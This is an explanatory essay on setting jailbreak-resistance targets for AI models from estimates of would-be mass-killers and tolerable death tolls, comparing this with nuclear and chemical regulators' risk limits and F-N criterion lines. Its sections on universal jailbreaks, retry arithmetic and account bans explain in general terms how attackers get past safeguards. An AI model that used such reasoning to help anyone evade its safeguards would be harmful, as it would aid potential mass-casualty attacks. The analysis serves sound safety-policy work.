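# Deriving jailbreak-resistance targets from estimates of attacker numbers

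## The calculation and its terms

A jailbreak-resistance target is a limit on how often people with harmful aims may get past an AI model's safeguards. As safeguards, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, run classifiers (smaller models that screen what users send and what the model answers), and ban the accounts of users who keep asking. A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets harmful help from a model despite these safeguards. Some jailbreaks work for only a single question, but a universal jailbreak works across nearly all harmful requests, and anyone who learns of it can reuse it.

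The harm considered here is mass killing, for instance with a biological weapon. One way to set a target is to start with the number of extra deaths a year that a decision-maker will accept and an estimate of how many people will try to use the model for mass killing. A division then gives the largest share of those people who can be allowed to get past the safeguards.

Nobody can say how robust safeguards need to be without both inputs. Safeguards that stop 99 attackers in 100 would let one through about once in ten thousand years if one person a century made a serious attempt, but ten a year if a thousand people a year did. Asking for the strongest possible safeguards does not help, because a classifier that blocks more attackers will tend to block more legitimate biologists too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the safety framework of the company that makes the Claude models,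 provides for trusted users whom the classifiers do not block. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models, frames the problem as choosing a metric for how well safeguards work and a threshold on that metric for a given level of risk.

### The basic equation

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues supplied the published basis for the equation. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) they wrote out, for a hypothetical developer, a structured argument that a model's safeguards keep risk below a threshold. Their model takes the expected number of attempts a year, the expected damage per success, and curves that relate the time an attacker invests to the chance of success. The risk that an AI model adds is the yearly risk with the safeguarded model available minus the yearly risk with no model at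 all. (The printed formula for the second of these uses the success curve for a model without safeguards. The definitions around it call for the curve without AI, so this looks like a misprint.)

A simpler version fits on one line. Suppose that an attacker either gets the help that the safeguards were meant to withhold, with probability *b*, or gets none of it and is no better off than if the model did not exist. Let p₀ be the chance that an attempt succeeds without the model and p₁ the chance that it succeeds with the model's unrestricted help. An attacker who faces the safeguards then succeeds with probability b × p₁ + (1 − b) × p₀. Subtract p₀, the chance the attacker had anyway, and what remains is b × (p₁ − p₀). Write *u* for that difference p₁ − p₀, multiply by the number of attempts and by the deaths per success, and the result is:

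**extra deaths a year = a × b × u × D**

The table gives the symbols, with values for an invented example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | Attempt rate: the expected number of attempts a year | 10 |
| u | Extra chance of success with the model's unrestricted help | 1 percentage point (from 1% to 2%) |
| D | Deaths per success | 1,000 |
| Δ | Added risk: extra expected deaths a year if every attacker had the model's unrestricted help | 100 |
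| T | Tolerable toll: extra expected deaths a year that the decision-maker accepts from the model | 1 |
| b | Bypass probability: the chance that one attacker gets the withheld help, over the whole attempt | set by the safeguards |
| b* | Required bypass probability: the largest b compatible with T | 1% |

To find b*, set the extra deaths equal to T and solve for b. This gives b* = T / (a × u × D). The denominator is the added risk, so the general form is:

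**b\* = T / Δ**

The general form is useful because Δ can be as detailed as the analyst likes. An analyst who distinguishes several kinds of attacker and weapon sums more terms to get Δ, but still divides T by Δ at the end, provided that the same b holds for all of them.

An attacker, in this calculation, is a person or small group who in a given year makes a serious attempt at mass killing and seeks a model's help. Clymer and colleagues count an attempt as serious only if a novice, whom they define as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, spends more than two weeks on it. A looser rule would include more attempts, most of them hopeless, so a would rise and u would fall. Either rule works if it is applied to both numbers. Multiplying a count made under the looser rule by a success rate estimated under the stricter one would overstate the risk.

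The baseline risk, a × p₀ × D, is the expected annual harm if the model were not available. It drops out in the subtraction, so a decision-maker who accepts T accepts it in addition to the harm attackers would have caused with textbooks and search engines.

### Why the relation is linear

The bypass probability b enters the equation once, as a multiplier, so halving it halves the extra deaths. This holds even when attackers' chances of bypassing the safeguards are correlated. If ten attackers all depend on the same universal jailbreak, and it is available in one year out of a hundred, all ten get help in that year and none does in the other ninety-nine. The average is 0.1 helped attackers a year, the same as if each had a separate 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is therefore also the same, although the bad year is far worse.

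The toll is not proportional to b if b affects the other terms. News of a working jailbreak might lead more people to try, in which case a rises with b and the toll grows faster than b. Clymer and colleagues assume in their simulations that the release of a jailbreak doesn't change the rate of attempts. Using an average u also gives too low a toll if the people who can get past safeguards are the ones most able to use what they get. If they are five times as likely as the average attacker to turn the help into deaths, the toll is five times what the equation gives.

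The all-or-nothing assumption is also rough. An attacker might learn something useful from questions on harmless-looking topics without ever using a jailbreak. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic listed this possibility but judged it unlikely because it had designed its classifiers to limit such tactics. Any deaths added by such help are not included in b. The assumption can also err in the other direction, because an attacker who spends months on failed jailbreaks may end up worse off than one who never used the model. Clymer and colleagues build their full model around that lost time, and measure safeguards by the hours they take from attackers instead of treating them as either intact or broken.

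### The example worked through

With the values in the table, ten attackers a year with unrestricted help would cause 10 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 100 extra deaths a year. The baseline in this invented example is also 100 deaths a year, because p₀ is also 1%. The decision-maker will accept one extra death a year, so b* is 1/100, and the safeguards must stop 99 attackers in 100.

Here, one expected death a year means one additional mass killing, with a thousand dead, every thousand years on average. One attacker gets help every ten years, and with b at 1%, that help turns failure into success one time in a hundred. Some people find one such killing harder to accept than a thousand accidents that each kill one person over the same period, so some regulators of hazardous industries limit frequency and death toll together, using an F-N curve.

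If the attempt rate rises to 100 a year and everything else stays the same, the added risk Δ becomes 1,000 deaths a year and b* falls to 0.1%, so the safeguards must stop 999 of every 1,000 attackers. With one attempt a year, b* is 10%. With one attempt a decade, Δ is one death a year and b* reaches 100%, so by this criterion the model needs no safeguards. In every case, the tolerable number of successful attackers is one every ten years.

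Uncertainty about the attempt rate, a, carries over to b*. Estimators often express uncertainty as a credible interval, a range that they believe contains the true value with a stated probability, usually 90%. If the interval for a ran from 1 to 100 attempts a year, the same calculation would give an interval for b* from 10% down to 0.1%. A developer might reach 10% with a decent classifier, while 0.1% allows only one failure in a thousand determined attempts.

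### Rates per prompt and per attacker

The bypass probability, b, is easy to confuse with other percentages that safeguard testers often report. The attack success rate is the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines, and testers may measure it with plainly worded requests that make no attempt to get around the safeguards. Both rates describe single exchanges with the model, while b covers all of one person's attempts, which may include hundreds of messages from several accounts over months.

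An attacker's chance of succeeding at least once, b, can be much higher than the chance that any single prompt succeeds. Suppose that each adversarial prompt has a 1% chance of success, that tries are independent, and that the attacker needs only one good answer. After 300 tries, b is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, so a safeguard that stops 99% of prompts stops only about one in twenty such attackers. To hold b at 1% over the same 300 tries, the success rate per prompt would have to be about 1 in 30,000.

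A weapon, though, probably takes more than one answer. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of queries over weeks if not months, because the biological work takes that long. Suppose the attacker needs 30 answers and each try has a 5% chance of success. If the attacker can retry without limit, each answer takes 20 tries on average and the whole set takes about 600. Over three months that is fewer than seven messages a day, and b is close to 100%. If the developer instead bans the attacker for good after the twentieth refusal, the attacker has almost no chance of collecting 30 answers first, and b is close to zero. The rate per prompt is 5% in both cases, so a test of single prompts would miss the effect of the ban.

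The weakest assumption in these calculations is that attempts succeed or fail independently. A measured success rate of 1% may mean that every prompt has a small chance of working, or that one phrasing in a hundred works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds that phrasing once can reuse it for every remaining question. For this reason, a universal jailbreak matters much more than its share of test prompts suggests, and evaluators have begun to measure how much effort a red team (people a developer pays to attack its own safeguards) needs to get through.

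### How developers state their aims

None of the developer frameworks covered here contains a b*, or a T from which to derive one. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared company frameworks with the European Union's AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to setting "clear and measurable thresholds" for acceptable risk. It found no numerical thresholds in Anthropic's ASL-3 deployment safeguards, which apply to models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It described the misuse thresholds in OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and Meta's frameworks at the time as qualitative. Only xAI, the maker of Grok, had a numerical threshold.

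xAI (2025) would deploy a system that answered fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries" from an internal set of biology and chemistry questions. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI had not said whether it would measure the rate with or without jailbreaks. This objection is serious because the figure is a refusal rate if jailbreaks are excluded and an attack success rate if they are included. Either way, it is the 5% from the example above, which is compatible with a bypass probability near zero or near one. The Future of Life Institute added that xAI had not tied the threshold to any specific threat scenario, so the 1 in 20 was not based on an attacker count or death toll.

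xAI has since dropped it. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) promises to apply acceptance criteria with "appropriate safety margins" and to weigh the scale and probability of harm, but gives no figure for any of these.

Anthropic still states its aims in words. Under version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 2026, its classifiers must be at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, an earlier screening system whose bypass probability the policy does not give. The policy also recommends that every frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. In the symbols above, this limits b × u, the increase in one attacker's chance of success. It does not include the attempt rate, so the standard would be the same for one attacker as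 for a thousand. In the February Risk Report, however, Anthropic named a change in the number of potential threat actors as a reason to revisit its argument.

Anthropic also states its overall verdicts in words rather than numbers. Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company raised its estimate of a different risk, that of misaligned models in high-stakes situations, from "very low" to "low".

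In the October 2026 edition of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic writes that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers", since attackers keep adapting. This is a good reason not to guarantee a number but a weaker reason not to set one as a target, because a developer can miss a target and report the miss.

The February Risk Report repeats one figure from an earlier Anthropic analysis. The company expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on "1 day out of 5–10, or less", and it knew of no such jailbreak in the preceding six months or more. This is a forecast about days, whereas b is about attackers. If such a jailbreak were available on one day in ten, independently from day to day, an attacker who checked daily for a month would have about a 96% chance of finding one at least once. One day of access may still be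 of little use to someone who needs weeks of guidance, particularly if, as Anthropic expects, the jailbreak also makes the model's answers worse. Turning the figure into a bypass probability would require an estimate of how much an attacker can get done in one day of access.

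## How nuclear and chemical regulators limit deaths

Regulators of nuclear power stations and chemical plants have put numbers on tolerable deaths for decades, which none of the AI developers' frameworks described above does. The regulators set some limits on the risk to any single person and others on accidents that kill many people at once.

### Individual and societal risk

Individual risk is one person's chance of dying from a given hazard in a year. Societal risk is the risk to a whole population, and regulators use the term mainly for accidents with many deaths. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, illustrates the difference with a car that has a 1 in 100,000 chance a year of killing someone through a technical fault. On average, 1,000 of these cars would kill one person a century, and 10 million would kill 100 people a year. The risk per car is the same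 in both cases, but the public would object if a government ignored 100 deaths a year from one defect.

The risk to any one person and the risk of many deaths at once can also differ at a single location. In *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), Britain's regulator of industrial safety, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gave the example of a supermarket near a chemical plant. Someone living there permanently might run a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. A shopper who visits for an hour a week runs far less risk, but the building is full of shoppers all day, so a major accident would be a disaster. When advising planning authorities, HSE therefore counted a shop holding 100 people as equivalent to ten houses.

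A limit on individual risk protects people from bearing an unfair share of a danger that benefits others. It doesn't stop a hazard from spreading to so many people that the total risk is large, and it treats a thousand separate deaths the same as a thousand deaths in one accident.

### Drawing an F-N curve

An F-N curve shows how often accidents of different sizes happen. The horizontal axis gives a number of deaths, n, and the vertical axis gives F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill n or more people. Both axes are logarithmic because death tolls can range from one to thousands, and frequencies from once a decade to once in a million years.

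Suppose that engineers have identified four possible accidents at an invented chemical plant.

| Accident | Deaths | Frequency a year | Average deaths a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small fire | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Large fire | 5 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Explosion | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.01 |
| Gas cloud | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The curve starts with the worst accident and adds the others in order of size. Only the gas cloud kills more than 20 people, so the curve is flat at 0.0001 from n = 21 to n = 100. The explosion kills 20, so from n = 6 to n = 20 the height is 0.0001 + 0.0005 = 0.0006. Adding the large fire gives 0.0026 from n = 2 to n = 5, and adding the small fire gives 0.0126 at n = 1, so the curve descends in steps from left to right.

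The plant's expected toll is the sum of the last column, 0.04 deaths a year, or one death every 25 years. Someone who has only the curve can get the same number by adding up F for every value of n: 0.0126 once, 0.0026 four times, 0.0006 fifteen times and 0.0001 eighty times. This works because an accident that kills five people counts towards F at n = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so it enters the sum five times. Readers cannot judge this sum by eye, because logarithmic axes compress the eighty steps between 21 and 100 into a short stretch of the graph.

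Some hazards kill often enough for analysts to draw the curve from records. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* does this to compare railway accidents with road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. A chemical plant or reactor that has never had a major accident has no such record, so engineers list the ways its equipment and operators could fail, estimate a probability for each, and combine them. HSE warned readers not to take a calculated frequency of 1 in a million a year literally, because the engineers may have overlooked something.

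### From Farmer's curve to the American safety goals

In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, proposed judging a reactor by both the frequency and the size of its possible accidents. Until then, designers had asked whether a reactor could withstand the worst accident they considered credible. Farmer objected that no sharp boundary separates credible accidents from incredible ones. He plotted the amount of radioactive iodine an accident would release against the accident's frequency, and drew a line between tolerable and intolerable combinations.

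The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400), led by Norman Rasmussen, extended the idea to deaths. It estimated how often accidents at a hundred reactors would kill a given number of people, and plotted the results beside those for air crashes, fires and dam failures. The reactors' curve lay far below the others. In 1978 a review panel concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainties. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil reactors, withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary in 1979, but engineers continued to use the method.

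The Commission's 1986 safety goals require a plant to add less than 0.1% to the background risks of early death and of death from cancer, according to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects risk limits from many industries. The goals do not include a line on an F-N graph. HSE put the average British risk of contracting a fatal cancer at 1 in 300 a year, and 0.1% of that would be about 3 in a million. A percentage goal should change with the background risk, but the post reports that the absolute figures in use are still based on American death rates from the 1980s.

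Nobody can observe a plant's contribution to cancer deaths at this level, so regulators set targets for accidents at the plant instead. The post lists American targets of about 1 in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and 1 in 100,000 for a large release of radioactivity. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe this as an indirect use of a risk limit, in which the regulator uses the limit to work out which safety measures a plant needs rather than comparing each plant's estimated risk with it.

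### Limits for individuals and the ALARP band

Britain published its limits because of a planning inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B reactor. In his 1986 report, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the safety regulator, HSE, set out what levels of risk were tolerable, so that the public and Parliament could debate them. In its response, HSE called a risk acceptable if people are prepared to take it more or less as it is, and tolerable if they will live with it for some benefit, provided that someone keeps it under control and goes on reducing it.

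The distinction produces three bands of risk. Above an upper limit, the regulator rules an activity out whatever its benefits, barring exceptional reasons. Below a lower limit, the risk is "broadly acceptable" and the regulator does not usually ask for more. Between the limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

HSE set the upper limit for a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year from any large industrial plant, and the lower limit at 1 in a million. It chose these figures by comparing them with risks that people already ran. The most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE reasoned that people who neither chose the risk nor earned a wage from it should face at most a tenth of that, which was also the average risk of dying on the roads. One in a million was about the risk of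 electrocution at home. TU Delft estimated that a person living permanently at the upper limit would lose 117 days of life expectancy, compared with one day at the lower limit.

In his report on the Hinkley Point inquiry, Michael Barnes proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the new reactor. HSE adopted that figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for industry in general. It applied the stricter figure only where it thought designers could meet it.

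Inside the band, the operator weighs the cost of each further precaution against the deaths it would prevent. Suppose that 10,000 people each run a 1 in 50,000 risk of death a year, which makes 0.2 expected deaths a year, and that a new valve would halve the risk. The valve would then prevent 0.1 expected deaths a year. In 2001 the regulator valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the valve is worth about £100,000 a year. The regulator lets an operator refuse a precaution only if the cost is grossly out of proportion to the benefit. The operator would probably have to buy the valve if it cost £150,000 a year, but not if it cost £10 million a year.

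Regulators rely mostly on ALARP, because few activities come near the upper limit. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which extended the nuclear framework to all industry, observed that the limits "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the yearly risk of death was about 1 in 21,000 for construction workers and 1 in 15,000 for miners and quarry workers, against a limit for workers of 1 in 1,000. The public's risk from gas was 1 in 1.5 million, below even the lower limit. The regulator still pursued landlords who skipped safety checks, because public anger at gas deaths did not depend on the average risk.

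### Criterion lines in Britain and the Netherlands

Limits for individuals leave societal risk open. To limit that, a regulator can draw a criterion line on the F-N graph and treat a plant as intolerable if any part of its curve lies above the line. On logarithmic axes the usual choice is a straight line, which has the formula:

**F(n) ≤ C / n^α**

An anchor and a slope determine the line. The anchor is one point on the line, such as C, the permitted frequency of accidents that kill at least one person. The slope is −α, so a larger α makes the permitted frequency fall faster as the death toll rises. Some regulators also end the line at a maximum number of deaths and permit no accidents above it, however rare.

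The British limit derives from a judgement about Canvey Island, a cluster of refineries and gas stores on the Thames with a town beside it. Government analysts estimated the chance of a disaster there, the operators made improvements, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. In 2001 HSE drew on that judgement to propose that an accident killing 50 or more people was intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeded 1 in 5,000 a year. This fixes one point on a log-log graph of frequency against deaths, and setting limits for other death tolls also requires a slope. An official study of the transport of dangerous substances had already used a slope of −1, which would put the limit at 0.01/n a year for accidents killing n or more people.

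That study also started from Canvey Island, but according to HSE it took the just-tolerable point to be 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000 a year. Its line therefore lay at 0.1/n, ten times higher than a line of the same slope through the 2001 anchor. The passage that introduces the 2001 figure cites the same island and the same ministers but does not mention the change. Because two readings of one political decision can differ by a factor of ten, the limit is hardly more precise than an order of magnitude.

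According to TU Delft, the Dutch limit for industrial installations is 0.001/n² accidents a year with at least n deaths. It permits an accident with at least one death once in 1,000 years, at least ten deaths once in 100,000 years, and at least a hundred deaths once in 10 million years. The limit applies to each establishment separately. A review of European practice by the Danish EPA (2009) found a convergence on the same values, together with an individual risk of 1 in a million a year.

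The invented plant from above shows how far the two countries differ.

| Deaths, n or more | Plant's frequency a year | British anchor extended, 0.01/n | Dutch line, 0.001/n² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.0126 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.0026 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |
| 20 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.0000025 |
| 50 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0000004 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

The British regulator specified a limit only at 50 deaths, and the plant meets it by a factor of two. On the line extended from that point, the plant narrowly fails at 1, 5 and 20 deaths. It exceeds the Dutch line everywhere, by a factor of 13 at one death and 1,000 at 100 deaths.

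To comply with the Dutch line, the plant's owner would have to show that the gas cloud happens less than once in 10 million years, which no one can check against experience. Different teams' models can also give the same type of plant different levels of risk. According to the Danish EPA's *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, the Netherlands dealt with this by standardising the calculation in official handbooks, in the belief that comparable results matter more than absolutely correct ones. A Dutch frequency of 1 in 10 million is therefore best read as a score under an agreed method, and it would be unwise to apply the same number to a hazard that has no such method.

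### What the slope implies

With a slope of −1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Along the extended British line, the regulator would tolerate 10 deaths once in 1,000 years, 100 deaths once in 10,000 years, or 1,000 deaths once in 100,000 years. Each averages one death a century. TU Delft calls this slope risk neutral because a death counts the same whether the accident kills one person or 1,000.

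With a slope of −2, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Under the Dutch line, an accident that kills 1,000 people may happen only once in a billion years, an average of one death per million years. An accident that kills one person may happen once in 1,000 years, so the regulator tolerates a thousand times more expected deaths from accidents that kill one person than from those that kill 1,000.

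*F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides by the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj, expresses this weighting in money. It values one death at 7 million Swiss francs in an accident that kills nobody else. A slope of −2 then implies a value of 700 million francs per death in an accident that kills 100 people, and 7 billion per death in one that kills 1,000. To justify that value, the 1,000-death accident would have to do nearly 7 trillion francs of harm beyond the deaths themselves. With a slope of −3, the extra harm would have to be about 7,000 trillion francs, which is about 70 times the world's yearly economic output.

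A large accident may reasonably count as worse than the same number of deaths spread out, because it can also make land uninhabitable, overwhelm hospitals and end public consent to an industry. HSE noted that a disaster at Canvey Island or a flood over the Thames Barrier would have catastrophic effects well beyond the deaths. Høj advises estimating such consequences and adding them to the account, because a slope chosen for how it looks on a graph can imply a price that nobody would defend. British practice was similar in one respect, in that the transport study made no adjustment for aversion to large accidents.

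### A national limit divided among installations

A limit for each site does not cap the national total, because every new plant gets its own allowance. HSE acknowledged this when it described its advice on building near hazardous plants. It said that each development added very little to the national risk, but that it had assessed more than 5,000 of them in 15 years, and together they would have added a significant amount without controls.

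Britain tried to set national limits, with little success. The transport study multiplied the risk per tonne of dangerous goods at Canvey Island by the tonnage handled in the whole country, and called the result a "national scrutiny level". Its committee could not decide whether a risk above that level was intolerable or only needed a closer look. The 1988 edition of the tolerability document suggested that one considerable accident in 10,000 years would be just tolerable from a whole programme of modern nuclear reactors. In the revised edition, HSE dropped the programme-wide figure in favour of a limit for each plant, partly because ministers would approve reactors one at a time.

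Dutch engineers worked in the opposite direction. J. K. Vrijling and colleagues, building on work by the Dutch advisory committee on flood defences, started from a limit for the country and derived the allowance for each site. In the form that TU Delft gives, the national criterion is:

**E(N) + k × σ(N) ≤ 100 × β**

E(N) is the expected number of deaths a year from the activity nationwide. σ(N) is the standard deviation, which measures how far a single year's deaths tend to be from that average. The multiplier k represents aversion to bad years, and Vrijling and colleagues proposed a value of 3. The policy factor β depends on how voluntary the risk is and who benefits. It is 100 for mountaineering, 1 for driving, 0.1 for floods and 0.01 for a factory next door. Vrijling and colleagues took these values from accident statistics, assuming that people have decided to accept the risks they live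 with.

The standard deviation penalises rare disasters. Take one system that kills a single person with a probability of 1% a year, and another that kills 100 people with a probability of 0.01%. Both have an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. The standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so the left-hand side of the criterion comes to 0.31 for the small accidents and 3.01 for the large ones. (The textbook's table prints 0.0099 as the standard deviation for the small accidents, which is its square.)

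To divide the national limit, suppose that there are M similar installations, each with a small probability p a year of an accident that kills n people. Nationwide, the expected toll is M × p × n, and the standard deviation is close to n × √(M × p). For rare, large accidents the standard deviation is so much bigger that the expected toll hardly matters, and the criterion reduces to k × n × √(M × p) ≤ 100 × β. Solving for p gives:

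**p ≤ C / n², where C = (100 × β / (k × √M))²**

This criterion line has a slope of −2, which here follows from the use of a standard deviation. The allowance also depends on the number of installations, and C halves if that number doubles.

For chemical plants, the TU Delft textbook uses β = 0.03, M = 1,000 and k = 3, and the formula gives C = 0.001, exactly the official Dutch line. This match does not independently confirm the line, because β had to be chosen to reproduce it. The textbook's own table gives β = 0.01 for a factory, which would make C about 0.0001, nine times stricter. The derivation therefore shows the national tolerance implied by the line. For the hundred or so areas that Dutch dikes protect, the same formula gives C = 0.11, so the permitted frequency of a flood is about a hundred times that of an industrial accident with the same number of deaths.

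### Evans and Verlander's objection

A regulator who applies a criterion line looks only at the point where a plant's curve comes closest to the line or rises furthest above it. In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) argued that this leads to unreasonable and inconsistent conclusions.

The conclusions can be unreasonable because the rest of the curve makes no difference. Høj illustrates this with a line at 0.01/n, the same height as the extended British one. A plant with one possible accident, at a point on the line, has an expected toll of 0.01 deaths a year. A second plant, whose curve touches the line at every number of deaths from 1 to 1,000, has an expected toll of 0.075 deaths a year. Yet the regulator judges both to be exactly at the limit.

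A criterion line of slope −1 allows a plant an expected toll of up to C × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) deaths a year, a sum that grows without limit as larger accidents are included. For the line 0.01/n, it reaches about 0.14 deaths a year when accidents of up to a million deaths are included. With a slope of −2, the corresponding sum, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., never exceeds 1.65, so a plant that complies with the Dutch line has an expected toll of at most 0.0016 deaths a year. Anyone who derives a tolerable toll from a criterion line must therefore assume a shape for the curve beneath it.

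The charge of inconsistency is that two systems, each just tolerable alone, may not be just tolerable when judged together against the sum of their allowances. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, give an example. One system kills 10 people once every ten years, and another kills 100 people once a century. The criterion line allows each system 1/n accidents a year with n or more deaths, and both lie exactly on it. The line for the pair is 2/n. Together they have 0.11 accidents a year with 10 or more deaths, which is 55% of the allowed 0.2, and 0.01 a year with 100 deaths, which is 50% of the allowed 0.02. The pair passes easily, although neither system has become safer.

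If both frequencies rise by half, each system exceeds its own line by 50%, so a regulator who assesses them separately must reject both. Together they reach 82.5% of the joint allowance, so a regulator who assesses them as a pair must approve them. A company could thus pass or fail depending on how it groups its sites. This cannot happen with a limit on expected deaths. Each system averages 1.5 deaths a year against an allowance of 1, and the pair averages 3 against an allowance of 2, so the regulator rejects them either way. Evans and Verlander therefore recommended that decision-makers drop the lines and minimise the expected harm from accidents.

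HSE conceded in 2001 that the method had drawbacks, but said that "in the absence of much else" it had proved helpful if used sensibly. HSE also fixed the grouping in advance, defining a single industrial activity as, for instance, everything that one company controls at one location. Operators therefore can't choose whichever grouping suits them, though the result still depends on where HSE drew the boundary.

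A defender of the lines can also reject the premise. Someone who wants above all to avoid catastrophes, and only then to reduce the average toll, has a coherent aim, but counting expected deaths does not serve it. Evans and Verlander's rule allows for this because "harm" need not be proportional to deaths. A regulator could count 1,000 deaths in one accident as 10,000 units of harm and still add up expected harm across sites without contradiction. It would then have to state that weight openly, whereas the slope of a line on a graph can leave it unstated. The objection to criterion lines succeeds against using one as the only test, but it is much weaker against using one to pick out the sites that need a closer look.

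### Guidance or hard limit

That second use is close to what regulators say they intend. HSE described all its numerical criteria as "merely guidelines to be interpreted with commonsense". It restricted the figure of 50 deaths to major industrial installations, and said that it might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, says that the document setting out the criteria was meant to tell outsiders how HSE reached decisions, while inspectors worked from separate guidance for each sector. When HSE later estimated societal risk around Britain's major-hazard sites, about 50 of some 1,400 exceeded the criterion.

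The Dutch line is more firmly built into procedure, but permit decisions do not depend on it alone either. A local authority must justify permitting a plant above the line, and TU Delft points out that it must also justify permitting one below. The limit on individual risk is stricter in practice. It is 1 in a million a year for new developments. For small offices and similar buildings already near a plant, the Dutch allow 1 in 100,000 but aim for 1 in a million.

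British policy on societal risk remained unfinished after 2001. The government consulted on new rules for taking societal risk into account around chemical sites. HSE's *Societal Risk*, a briefing for the expert group that advised on the replies, lists technical problems in estimating societal risk that had to be solved before regulators could apply such rules. For nuclear power, HSE had offered its best estimate of the risks and held that Parliament and the public should weigh them against the benefits.

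## Applying these limits to AI misuse

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds, under which a developer commits to stronger safeguards once a model has a specified ability, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Regulators of hazardous industries instead use risk thresholds to limit how many people a plant may kill. A risk threshold specifies a likelihood and a severity of harm, as a criterion line does. A required bypass probability can be derived only from a risk threshold, so the calculation depends on whether risk thresholds suit AI.

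### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues argued for risk thresholds in 2024, mainly on the grounds that the public cares about deaths and damage, and capability is only a proxy for these. Developers who set capability thresholds tend to ask whether an ability could lead to mass death and neglect how likely that is. A capability threshold stays the same whether one person a decade wants to misuse the model or a thousand people a year do.

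Counting harm in one unit also exposes inconsistencies between safeguards. Suppose a company's rules for chemistry leave ten expected deaths a year and its rules for biology leave 0.1. The company could probably save lives by moving staff from biology to chemistry, but it would not notice this by looking only at capabilities. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates would be enough to show this without a limit. A limit adds an advance commitment. A company that has just paid to train a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable, and will find that harder if it has already written down how much is too much. A limit on harm also leaves the choice of precautions open, so a regulator does not have to prescribe a classifier that may be obsolete in a year.

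The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably. One reason is that there are few past incidents to learn from. Another is that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, but governments hold the intelligence on how many people might attempt an attack. A developer may therefore have to guess the attempt rate, even though a government has better information about it.

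Companies may also lower their estimates to stay under a limit they cannot change. As one remedy, Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting an attack into stages and having different assessors estimate the model's effect on each. This makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but a bias that the assessors share compounds when their estimates are multiplied together. If five assessors each halve their figure to please the company, the product is 32 times too low.

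Regulators can specify which harms count, even if, as some critics argue, AI models resemble electricity in having countless uses that suppliers can neither foresee nor police. The case for holding developers responsible is strongest where a single event does great harm and the developer supplies the user directly. Mass killing with the help of a chatbot usually meets both conditions. Critics also point out that it is hard to agree on a tolerable number of deaths, but developers who release a model have already accepted some risk without saying how much.

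Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A developer would choose a tolerable level of harm, model how a capability could lead to it, and then decide where to set a capability threshold and which safeguards to apply above it. Deriving b* is one way to choose those safeguards. Crossing a risk threshold might oblige the developer to tell its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically block a release. The developer could even keep a capability threshold that looks too lax given the risk estimates, if it had good reason to distrust them. That is sensible while the estimates may be wrong by a factor of ten, but it restores some of the discretion that a limit fixed in advance was supposed to remove.

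### Proposals since 2024

Experts seem to share this ambivalence. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports how 166 specialists from government, business, universities and civil society rated statements in autumn 2024, from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). On average, they agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (1.22) and that companies might play down risks to stay under them (1.44). The average was exactly 0 on whether a breach should automatically stop a release. Respondents mildly supported borrowing thresholds from other safety-critical industries (0.61), but agreed slightly more that such thresholds may not apply to AI (0.82).

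Private-sector respondents were less supportive of limits on harm. They were neutral on whether developers should base capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents mildly agreed (0.70). Respondents were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea at all, which may have made thresholds look more popular than they are.

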